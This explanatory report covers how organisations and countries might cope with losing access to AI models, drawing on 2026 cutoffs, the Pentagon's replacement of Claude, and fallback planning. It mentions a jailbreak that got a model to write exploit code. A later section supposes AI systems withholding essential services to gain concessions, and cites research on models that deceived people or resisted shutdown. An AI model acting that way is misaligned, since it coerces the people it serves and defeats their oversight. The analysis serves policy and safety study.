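Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Trump administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the model, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

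Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. In its later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so requiring this of every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

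Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. The government's worry had some basis. Anthropic itself said that Mythos was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that only the safeguards kept the public from using the same abilities through Fable. A jailbreak that does little harm may still mean that a worse one exists. But this risk would more easily justify an urgent investigation than an order with no notice, no stated evidence and no way to appeal.

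#### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organisations, about 100 by most reports. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban because Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for its own tests. The filter also blocks more harmless requests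 during ordinary programming, which makes Fable slightly less useful to customers than it was before the cutoff.

### Why the damage was small

Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but very few of them could have come to depend on it in three days. Forrester thought businesses were unlikely to have suffered much, because most had not yet built Fable into their products. Those that had could go back to the older model they had used the week before. In the bargaining formula, the replacement time was close to zero for most customers.

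The episode therefore shows how fast access can end, and that a supplier may be unable to give any warning. It provides little evidence about what would happen if a hospital lost a model it had used every day for two years, with staff trained to work with it and no older version to return to. Suppose a company's 100 programmers get as much done with an older AI model as 130 would without AI, and as much as 135 with a new one. Losing the new model and returning to the older one would reduce their output by about 4 percent, while losing every model would reduce it by about 26 percent. The second loss would be larger if the company had dismissed some of the people who could do the work without AI.

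### Britain tries to estimate the cost

Britain asked Washington for an exemption in June and did not get one, according to The Next Web. In early July, a House of Commons committee warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that researchers told Parliament that week that Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent of the world total. Foreign cloud companies run the rest of Britain's capacity and could disable it from abroad. By this estimate, about 97.5 percent of the AI computing capacity in Britain would offer no protection if those companies or their governments restricted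 access.

In August the Financial Times reported that the British government had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI would cost the economy. Officials expected to finish within weeks, according to a Bulgarian summary of the story, Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. The government does not appear to have published a result.

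As part of the assessment, officials also wanted to know whether foreigners with the newest models could find and exploit security holes in British systems before anyone patched them, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), a software vendor's account of the same report. This harm does not depend on how much British companies use a model, because it comes from attackers having the model when defenders do not.

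The economic question was how much British firms would lose if they had to wait even a few weeks for a model their competitors already had. That loss is worth estimating, but it resembles the 4 percent loss in the programmers' example. A government preparing for coercion would also need to estimate what each service would lose if the models it already uses were cut off, and how long replacing them would take.

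Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging because Anthropic could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, so the order hurt the United States too. He also warned that Washington could use access to AI as leverage. The protection he describes may not last. After the order, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Forrester expects controls similar to banks' identity checks. Once a supplier can identify its users' nationality, its government can cut off one country with much less harm to itself, which makes the threat more believable.

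Britain's options depend partly on whether it has anything to threaten in return. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the country was best placed to "build leverage in the stack" rather than make every part of an AI system at home, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Such leverage would create entanglement, meaning that a cutoff would hurt both sides. In October the government's science advisers urged it to keep its access to the best foreign models while developing some of its own capacity, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026).

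Abdillahi argued that African governments are more exposed because they have almost no AI infrastructure to fall back on or bargain with. Building it could take five to ten years, so she wants these governments to negotiate over access as a bloc now. She also fears a permanent two-tier system in which foreign customers keep their access but get a worse service, as happened with encryption in the 1990s, when American companies sold deliberately weakened security products abroad.

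### How long did the Pentagon take to replace Claude?

The US military had used Claude since 2024, including for classified work. Early in 2026, the Defense Department demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not agree to its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products.

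The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Officials had to start with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, and contractors had to certify that they had also removed Claude, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

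Within hours of the order, OpenAI signed a contract to replace Anthropic on the military's classified networks, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported. The switch itself took the remaining seven months. Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September. "These things are not just plug and play," Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said in the BBC story, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

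The 220 days are the best public evidence of how long a large organisation needs to replace a model it uses every day, but the Pentagon's circumstances affected the figure. It kept the old service until the new one was ready, so it had less reason to hurry, and it was fighting a war for much of that time. If Claude had stopped working on 27 February, staff might have moved the most urgent tasks within weeks. But the Pentagon has more money and engineers than almost any other customer, and several AI companies wanted its business. A hospital might take longer, especially if every other hospital were switching too.

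#### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued over both legal designations the government had used against it. In August a California judge found one to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The court held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent if it could deny, disrupt or limit functions the government considers necessary, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026). Anthropic was still challenging that ruling in November.

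By that reasoning, almost any company that runs a model and limits its use could count as a supply-chain risk. Governments outside the United States could apply the same test to all their American AI suppliers.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

In August 2026 SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, which lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it meant to end Cursor's access on 12 November, 76 days later, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

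The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, now called Grok Build, and adds newer ones. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company has disclosed the financial terms.

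Cursor would probably have coped well without OpenAI. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of user traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*. Cursor already offered models from Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI unit. It also had its own model, Composer, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run themselves, according to Kilo (2026), a competing toolmaker. Anthropic, which reportedly rents data-centre capacity from SpaceX and so had its own reasons to help, said within hours of OpenAI's announcement that it would add computing power to serve Claude to Cursor's users.

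A small share of traffic can still matter a lot to some users. A programmer who had set up an OpenAI model to review code automatically would have had to test another model or pay OpenAI directly for access. Direct access would remain possible, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all its direct supply of Claude models from Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than five days' notice. This followed reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Windsurf then offered its users Google's Gemini at a discount, according to Kilo.

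### Which of these were coercion?

| | Who cut off whom | Notice | Concession demanded | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government barred foreigners; Anthropic then cut off everyone | None | None from customers; security changes from Anthropic | Older models available at once; Fable back after 19 days |
| Defense Department | The department dropped its supplier, Anthropic | Six months, later extended | Yes, use of Claude for all lawful purposes | 220 days |
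| Cursor | OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor but did not | 76 days, later extended | None in public | Not tested |

The June suspension did not coerce the customers who lost the service. Washington asked nothing of them, and no report suggests that it asked Britain for anything in return for an exemption. The suspension did put pressure on Anthropic, which, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, had earlier resisted a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But a health inspector who closes a restaurant until the owner cleans the kitchen also uses pressure to get a concession, and most people would call that regulation rather than coercion. The hostility between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a reason to suspect other motives, but it does not prove them.

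The Pentagon's ultimatum was coercion, since it named a demand, a deadline and a penalty. But the Pentagon threatened to stop buying a service, not to stop providing one, so this was not service-denial coercion. The ultimatum failed: Anthropic gave up the contract, and the Pentagon had to spend seven months replacing a tool it was using in a war.

The Pentagon thought Anthropic was the side with too much power, and said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as Fortune (2026) reported. But Anthropic refused two uses without threatening to stop the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the two sides had discussed a smooth transition if they could not agree. A supplier that wanted to coerce the military would have threatened to switch Claude off during the war.

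OpenAI's notice to Cursor comes closest to service-denial coercion, because a supplier threatened to stop a service and later obtained better terms. On the public record it was not coercion, since OpenAI announced a decision and named no condition for reversing it. But the companies were talking throughout the autumn, and a private demand would have looked much the same from outside. If OpenAI made one, it had little leverage, because Cursor could move 5 percent of its traffic to other models and OpenAI may have wanted the sales as much as Cursor wanted the models.

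## What would a reserve against the loss of AI services consist of?

A reserve against the loss of AI services would consist of the means to produce answers, because nobody can stockpile future answers. An organisation can run a model on machines that no supplier can switch off, and employ people who can still do the work themselves.

Suppose a group of hospitals rents a model that drafts 2,000 discharge letters a day. Each letter tells the patient's own doctor what the hospital found and which medicines to continue. A hospital doctor takes five minutes to check a draft and 20 to write a letter from scratch.

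### A model on the hospital's own machines

The trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model are a very large file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary disks and take about six hours to download at one gigabit a second. Unlike stored oil, the file never runs out, but it is of little use without computers to run it.

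Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*. They also put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 such chips at $3–5 billion and its power use at 130–180 megawatts. Those figures give a rough estimate of what the hospitals would need, either for Kimi K3 or for a model a tenth of its size on eight chips:

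| | Kimi K3 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space | 2.8 terabytes | 280 gigabytes |
| Accelerators | 64 | 8 |
| Purchase price | $1.9–3.2 million | $240,000–400,000 |
| Power | 83–115 kilowatts | 10–14 kilowatts |
| Generator diesel per day | 540–750 litres | 70–90 litres |

A small buyer would probably pay more per chip than a company ordering 100,000.

If each letter has 500 words, the hospitals need a million words a day, or about 28 a second over ten hours. The larger system should be able to write thousands of words a second, so it would be almost idle. If the smaller model's letters are good enough, the hospitals could instead buy two small machines, kept at separate sites, for $480,000–800,000. Over five years that is at most $160,000 a year, while three engineers to maintain them might cost $450,000 a year. Sharing the engineers with other hospitals would save more than finding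 cheaper chips.

The hospitals should buy the machines before they need them, since a cutoff would send every other customer looking for the same chips. They could also give the machines some routine work every day, because a reserve in regular use is less likely to be unusable when it is needed. Swiss importers sell their old coffee and replace it for much the same reason.

#### How far behind is an open model?

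Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on hacking tasks in July. In one test, a model had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models did in about 20 cases. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole break-in once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

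The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. Hacking tests are also a poor guide to how well a model writes discharge letters, for which an older model may be adequate. The gap between open and closed models matters more to a hospital's security staff, because attackers may still have a better model after the defenders lose theirs. But Woodward and Rogoyski think much security work, such as sorting through alerts and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model. They also warn that the gap has fluctuated and may not stay small.

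#### What breaks when the model changes

Getting another model to run is often easier than making it work with the hospitals' existing prompts and software. The hospitals developed their prompts, the written instructions sent to the model with each case, through months of trial and error with one model, and another may follow them differently. For example, it might leave out an allergy that the old model always listed. If the model looks up blood results in another program, the new one may send its request in a form that the program rejects.

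The new model may also be less cautious. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when something is ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. A hospital accustomed to a more cautious model would have to write those limits itself.

Shelby recommends putting a common interface between an organisation's programs and whichever model they use, and avoiding features that only one supplier offers. This saves engineers from rewriting every program, but it doesn't make two models behave alike, so the hospitals still have to test the replacement model.

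Suppose the old model makes a serious error in 2 percent of drafts and the new one in 5 percent. In a test of 50 past cases, the hospitals would expect one error from the old model and two or three from the new one, too few to tell the models apart. With 500 cases they would expect 10 and 25, a fairly clear difference. At 15 minutes a case, checking the new model's 500 drafts takes 125 hours of doctors' time. If the hospitals do this checking before a cutoff, it doesn't add to their replacement time. They would need to repeat at least part of the test whenever they change their prompts or stored model.

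### A layered strategy for countries

Woodward and Rogoyski, who work at the University of Surrey, wrote their paper after the June suspension of Anthropic's models. They published it in August as a draft, without peer review. They want governments to combine several measures:

- Negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.
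- Run capable models on computers inside the country for government and critical infrastructure.
- Encourage organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight fallback, and to test the switch regularly.
- Share computing capacity with other countries.
- Train people who can test, adapt and operate AI systems.
- Keep paying for basic cyber security, which they think protects a poorer state more per pound than training its own model would.

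They estimate that enough domestic computing for the second measure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. At the prices above, $200 million would buy about 5,000 accelerators, enough to run 78 copies of Kimi K3. Spread over five years, that would cost about 58 cents a year per British resident, plus electricity and staff, compared with about CHF 15 per Swiss resident for the compulsory stocks. This much computing could support essential public services, but not everything British companies do with AI.

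The guarantees seem to be the weakest part of the strategy. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves point out that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because nobody could be sure that the United States would never deny its allies GPS. A guarantee might still be worth having if it gave customers a month's notice, because the hospitals could do most of their testing in that time.

#### Doubts about open and national models

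Access to open models also depends on politics. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, and China could restrict future releases. In July there were reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia and others publicly defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued against them in Washington. If America's allies had to adopt such a restriction, one government would control both their main supply and their fallback, and could cut off both at once.

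Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping a lawful copy of the model's weights and the machines to run them, instead of using the model through someone else's service. No one can remotely delete a file on a disconnected disk, although a government could still outlaw its use. Anyone with the file can also remove the model's safeguards, so a hospital would have to add and check its own.

They are more doubtful about countries training frontier models themselves. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. About 70 percent of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, involve a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.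 A country can therefore spend heavily on such a project and still depend on the government it was worried about.

A modest national model could still be a good fallback. Better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined country can always build something like last year's model. That might be enough for the letters. A country that only wants a fallback can instead adapt an open model to its own language for less than $10 million, Woodward and Rogoyski estimate.

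### Who does the work if no model is available?

Organisations often name human staff as their fallback for AI. Shelby objects that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The fallback works only if the staff are still employed, still know how to do the work, and practise often enough to stay good at it.

He grades each use of AI by how critical it is and how easily the organisation could manage without it. The second question has three possible answers: another model could take over, the service could continue in a reduced form, or there is no workable fallback. This gives four tiers:

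| | Another model or a reduced service is possible | No workable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Tier 2: maintain the fallback and rehearse it | Tier 1: inform the board, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| Less critical | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring | Tier 3: contain the risk and watch for growing reliance |

The discharge letters belong in Tier 1 because they are critical and the hospitals don't have enough doctors to write them if the model is unavailable. A patient could come to serious harm if their own doctor doesn't know about a new medicine. The hospitals' plan says that doctors will write the letters, which would put them in Tier 2 if there were enough doctors, but 2,000 letters at 20 minutes each would take 667 hours a day, compared with 167 hours for checking drafts. The extra 500 hours would require about 62 more doctors on eight-hour shifts.

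A one-page form with only the diagnosis, medicines and next appointment might take seven minutes to fill in. That adds 67 hours a day, or the work of about eight doctors. If the hospitals can find those hours, and the doctors have practised with the form, the letters move to Tier 2. A tested local model would also move them there and take far less of the doctors' time.

These preparations reduce what a supplier could demand. Suppose the hospitals need 220 days to replace their model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and an hour of a doctor's time costs $100. Writing full letters for that long would cost $11 million, but filling in the short form would cost about $1.5 million. The first figure is probably too low, because the hospitals couldn't hire 62 doctors overnight at normal pay.

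Shelby's examples are invented, and he accepts that his categories are rough and that a numerical score might be better. Two managers could also disagree about whether a service is critical. But the grading makes it harder to count staff who don't exist, which is its most useful feature.

### Do people lose skills they hand over to AI?

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

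Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4 percent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the tool caused the fall, it led doctors to find no adenoma in about 60 more patients per thousand. The average number of adenomas per examination did not change significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

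However, the later group of patients included more men and was slightly younger. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for sex and age, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Nor is it clear that the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

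In a letter titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may practise spotting growths less because they are paying more attention to other parts of the job. That could be a sensible use of their time, provided the hospital preserves enough skill for when the tool is absent. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant only to generate a hypothesis.

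#### A Norwegian trial found no loss

A later trial points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

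| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool, and they did no worse after losing it than before they had it.

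The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had lost it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian trial is closer to a cutoff, but its last phase averages results over many examinations. That average could hide a dip in the first few weeks, when a hospital under pressure would be deciding whether to give in. The trial also can't rule out a moderate loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

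*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October, classes the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. The Norwegian trial, which is not among the main studies the review appraises, strengthens the case for caution. Both studies lasted only months or a few years and involved doctors who had learned to work without AI, so they can't show what would happen to people who never had to learn.

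### Would regular practice without AI help?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a mathematical model of skill and reliance on AI. Its main equation is:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of their work they hand over to AI. The first part is learning, which happens only through work that people still do themselves and is very slow for someone with almost no skill left. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people hand over more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small number that lets people with no skill start learning again. In a second equation, people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are and when others are doing the same.

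The researchers then simulated 100 people with an AI whose capability was 0.9 on the same scale. Skill settled at 0.127 when the AI was always available and at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high, when it was unavailable 25 percent of the time. In a separate simulation, making people do 20 percent of their tasks without AI raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305.

These numbers come from a computer model, not from observations of people. The model assumes that practice builds skill and disuse erodes it, which guarantees the direction of the result. The size of the result depends heavily on the assumptions, and other settings gave improvements from 1.2-fold to 11-fold. The forgetting rate for medicine comes from the Polish study alone, and the later Norwegian results would suggest a much lower rate. Park and colleagues accept that existing evidence doesn't confirm their central prediction, that skill collapses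 suddenly once AI becomes good enough.

Even if the model is right, a skill level of 0.346 may be too low for a usable fallback. The researchers treat anything below 0.3 as a collapse, and keeping skill above 0.5 required practice on 40 percent of tasks. A hospital would need to know how much skill its patients' safety requires, and it can't get that from the model.

### What practice costs, and who pays

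Park and colleagues put the loss from working without AI at about 20 percent of a day's output, but they did not measure it. Working without AI one day a week would then reduce weekly output by 4 percent. In the earlier example of programmers who produce 130 units with AI and 100 without, the reduction would be 4.6 percent.

For ordinary work, practising without AI one day a week gives up a lot of output for the protection it provides. Suppose programmers who never practise would produce only 80 units after losing AI, while those who practise would still produce 100. In a 220-day cutoff, practice would save about 9 percent of a year's output, so one day a week would be worthwhile only if the company expected such a cutoff about every two years. If one day a month preserved just as much skill, it would be worthwhile for a cutoff every eight years or so, but nobody has established how much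 practice is enough to preserve that skill.

The case for practice is much stronger when it uses a simple version of an essential task. If the hospitals use the short form one day a month, the extra time costs about $80,000 a year. In a 220-day cutoff, being able to use it instead of writing full letters would save them $9.5 million. The practice pays for itself if they expect such a cutoff even once in 120 years, and it also lets them test whether the form works.

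Practising without AI can also mean worse care for some patients. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they did not. At those rates, switching the tool off one day in five would mean finding adenomas in about 16 fewer patients per thousand. There might be no such loss with experienced doctors like those in Norway, who did no better with the tool. Trainees could practise on simulators, which van de Sande and colleagues suggest as an alternative to routine work without AI.

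Most employers probably won't practise working without AI enough unless a rule requires it. The employer loses output during practice, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to other organisations that a coercer might have threatened next. A company that skips practice can also undercut one that doesn't, but a sector-wide rule would remove that advantage. The American aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly by hand during quieter parts of a flight, although a recommendation is easier to ignore than a rule.

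The state could pay for practice in public hospitals, as Sweden's does for its grain reserve. For private companies, it could copy the Swiss by putting a small levy on AI services and using the money to reimburse organisations that keep a working fallback. If a country spent $2 billion a year on AI services, a 2 percent levy would raise $40 million a year. That would buy the $200 million of accelerators over five years but leave nothing for practice. Whoever funds the practice, staff will have to work late if managers keep the usual targets on practice days, and they will soon find reasons to switch the AI back on.

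## Would these measures work if an AI system itself withheld the service?

Suppose AI systems run a country's food deliveries, electricity grid and hospital schedules, and their aims differ from those of the people they serve. They could, without using force, stop work until they got something they wanted, such as more computing power or fewer restrictions. They might not even need to threaten this. If switching them off would also stop these services, the government might leave them on and tolerate behaviour it would otherwise forbid.

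The bargaining formula applies to both versions. With no reserve, the outage in the earlier example costs €18 billion, whether the AI systems stop work or the government stops them. A reserve lowers that cost in both cases, so it also makes it cheaper for the government to switch the systems off.

This scenario is a projection, and there seems to be no public case of an AI system stopping an essential service to gain a concession. The nearest evidence is research cited in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown. A model that resists shutdown in a test is far less capable than one that could withhold a country's food deliveries to force a concession. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take the danger seriously but accept that many catastrophe scenarios need capabilities that nobody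 has yet demonstrated.

### Who depends on whom?

People can also withhold services, as when workers strike, soldiers refuse orders or taxpayers stop cooperating. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without them. For more than a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to pay for labour. States need citizens' taxes, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police.

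If AI systems did most of this work, people would have less to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway's government is responsive despite its large oil revenue, perhaps because the country was a democracy before it found the oil. In their argument, companies and governments would hand over the work because competitors were doing so, without any AI system having to plan a takeover.

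Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, turns a similar worry into a bargaining model. People and AI divide a fixed amount of resources, and the AI gives people a share only if it needs them, fears them or cares about them. For an AI that doesn't care, a bargain can leave people better off than they were before AI only if:

share of resources people need < (1 − θ) + γ

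The share on the left is what people need to be as well off as before. θ (theta) is the fraction of its potential output the AI could produce without people, so 1 − θ is the fraction it gains from their cooperation. γ (gamma) is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the same output.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive, so people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before, and that this share is also enough to keep them working. If the AI could produce 70 percent of its output alone, people's cooperation is worth the other 30 percent, and a bargain can leave them better off. If it could produce 90 percent alone, their cooperation is worth only 10 percent, so they must also be able to do damage worth more than another 10 percent. Suppose they can do damage worth 15 percent. If the AI's potential output then grows tenfold while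 the damage they can do stays the same, that damage falls to 1.5 percent of output and no such bargain is possible.

After that, people stay as well off as before only if the AI gives weight to their welfare. If the AI would always seek more resources, the necessary weight approaches 100 percent as it becomes more capable. With the same one-fifth share and an AI that no longer needs people, Mohseni's formula gives a minimum weight of 24 percent at a capability of 1, 76 percent at 10 and 97 percent at 100. The units of capability are arbitrary, so only the upward trend is meaningful.

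The theorem shows what follows if AI comes to need people less and fear them less. Mohseni defends the assumption that this will happen but doesn't prove it. Most of the results also treat all people as one party and all AI systems as another, though real governments and companies would compete with each other.

Stocks and fallbacks also reduce another quantity in the model, the amount people would lose if bargaining failed. A smaller loss never lowers the share people get in a bargain and may raise it. If they would lose nothing, they keep what they had even when the AI has no use for them. But Mohseni points out that an AI could also outbid people for land, energy and materials. A food reserve gives little protection against that, because people who rely on it will eventually need farmland again.

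### What happens to each measure?

A country that runs its grid, deliveries and hospitals on copies of one model effectively has a single supplier, however many companies sell it. In the earlier example, a second supplier selling the same model would not shorten the 88 hours a year without service. A copy on the customer's own machines doesn't help either, because it may refuse for the same reason as the suppliers' copies.

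A model from another developer should be more independent, but perhaps not completely. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, occasionally hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their accounts entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

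Stocks help only if people can distribute them without AI. In the bargaining example, a 180-day food reserve would normally reduce leverage to zero. Suppose that without AI to plan routes and run warehouses, people can deliver only 40 percent of what the country needs each day. The shortage then costs €60 million a day from the start, or €10.8 billion over 180 days, and three fifths of the food is still in storage at the end. Sweden has a simpler version of this problem because it can't yet mill its northern grain locally.

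Repair may depend on AI too. If AI runs the factories that make spare parts, even an independent crew with its own tools could run out of parts.

An agency might ask an AI system to draft its continuity plan and then keep the plan on a server that the system manages. The system would then have the agency's estimate of how many days it could last without the service, and it might hold the only up-to-date list of successors and contacts. People should therefore write and check the essential parts themselves and keep printed copies.

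Who or what stops the service matters least for the simplest measures. Banknotes, a printed medication list and three days of food in a cupboard work the same way regardless. Offline card payments should also keep working for a while.

Fines and court orders would give an AI system little reason to resume work. But its supplier would probably be on the customer's side, which is a major difference from coercion by a company or a government. Anthropic had to obey when the US government ordered the June suspension, whereas if a model refused to work, its developer would want to fix it and could offer an older version in the meantime, provided that version didn't share the problem.

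Deterrence is harder to predict. Unlike a company, which loses sales during a cutoff, an AI system might lose nothing by waiting. The reserve would then have to last the full 180 days to make a cutoff pointless. But an AI system could lose its position for good if people replace it. Gruetzemacher expects well-prepared societies to deter hostile AI systems by making a takeover harder to plan. That assumes the system estimates its chances of success and acts on the estimate, as a calculating human coercer would.

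#### Taking the work back

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the right to switch a system off means little if nobody else can do its work. An organisation may have legal authority over the system and physical access to the machines, yet be unable to use either because it has no workable alternative. They think independent fallbacks, staff who still know the work and tested changeover procedures can keep delegation reversible.

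Their analysis is conceptual, so it can't establish how much testing is enough. But it suggests a useful measurement. A food distributor could run its deliveries without AI for a day and record what share of them arrived. If the result was 40 percent, the government would know that its 180-day reserve offered much less protection than it appeared to. The fallback should also use different communications and data from the main system, to avoid the common-cause failures that Sienicki and Sienicki warn about.

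### Reasons to doubt the scenario

AI systems currently need people at least as much as people need them. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People build and maintain nearly all of these. An AI system that shut down the electricity grid would endanger its own power supply. In Mohseni's terms, θ is still low, so people have plenty of leverage.

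However, most people don't control any of these supplies. Mohseni shows that a group gains nothing from supplying something the AI can buy equally well from others, because competing suppliers undercut one another. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the most advanced chips. The owners of a chip factory might gain from a bargain that leaves hospital patients worse off. Cutting off an AI system's power also cuts off the services it provides, so people can safely threaten to do so only if they have fallbacks.

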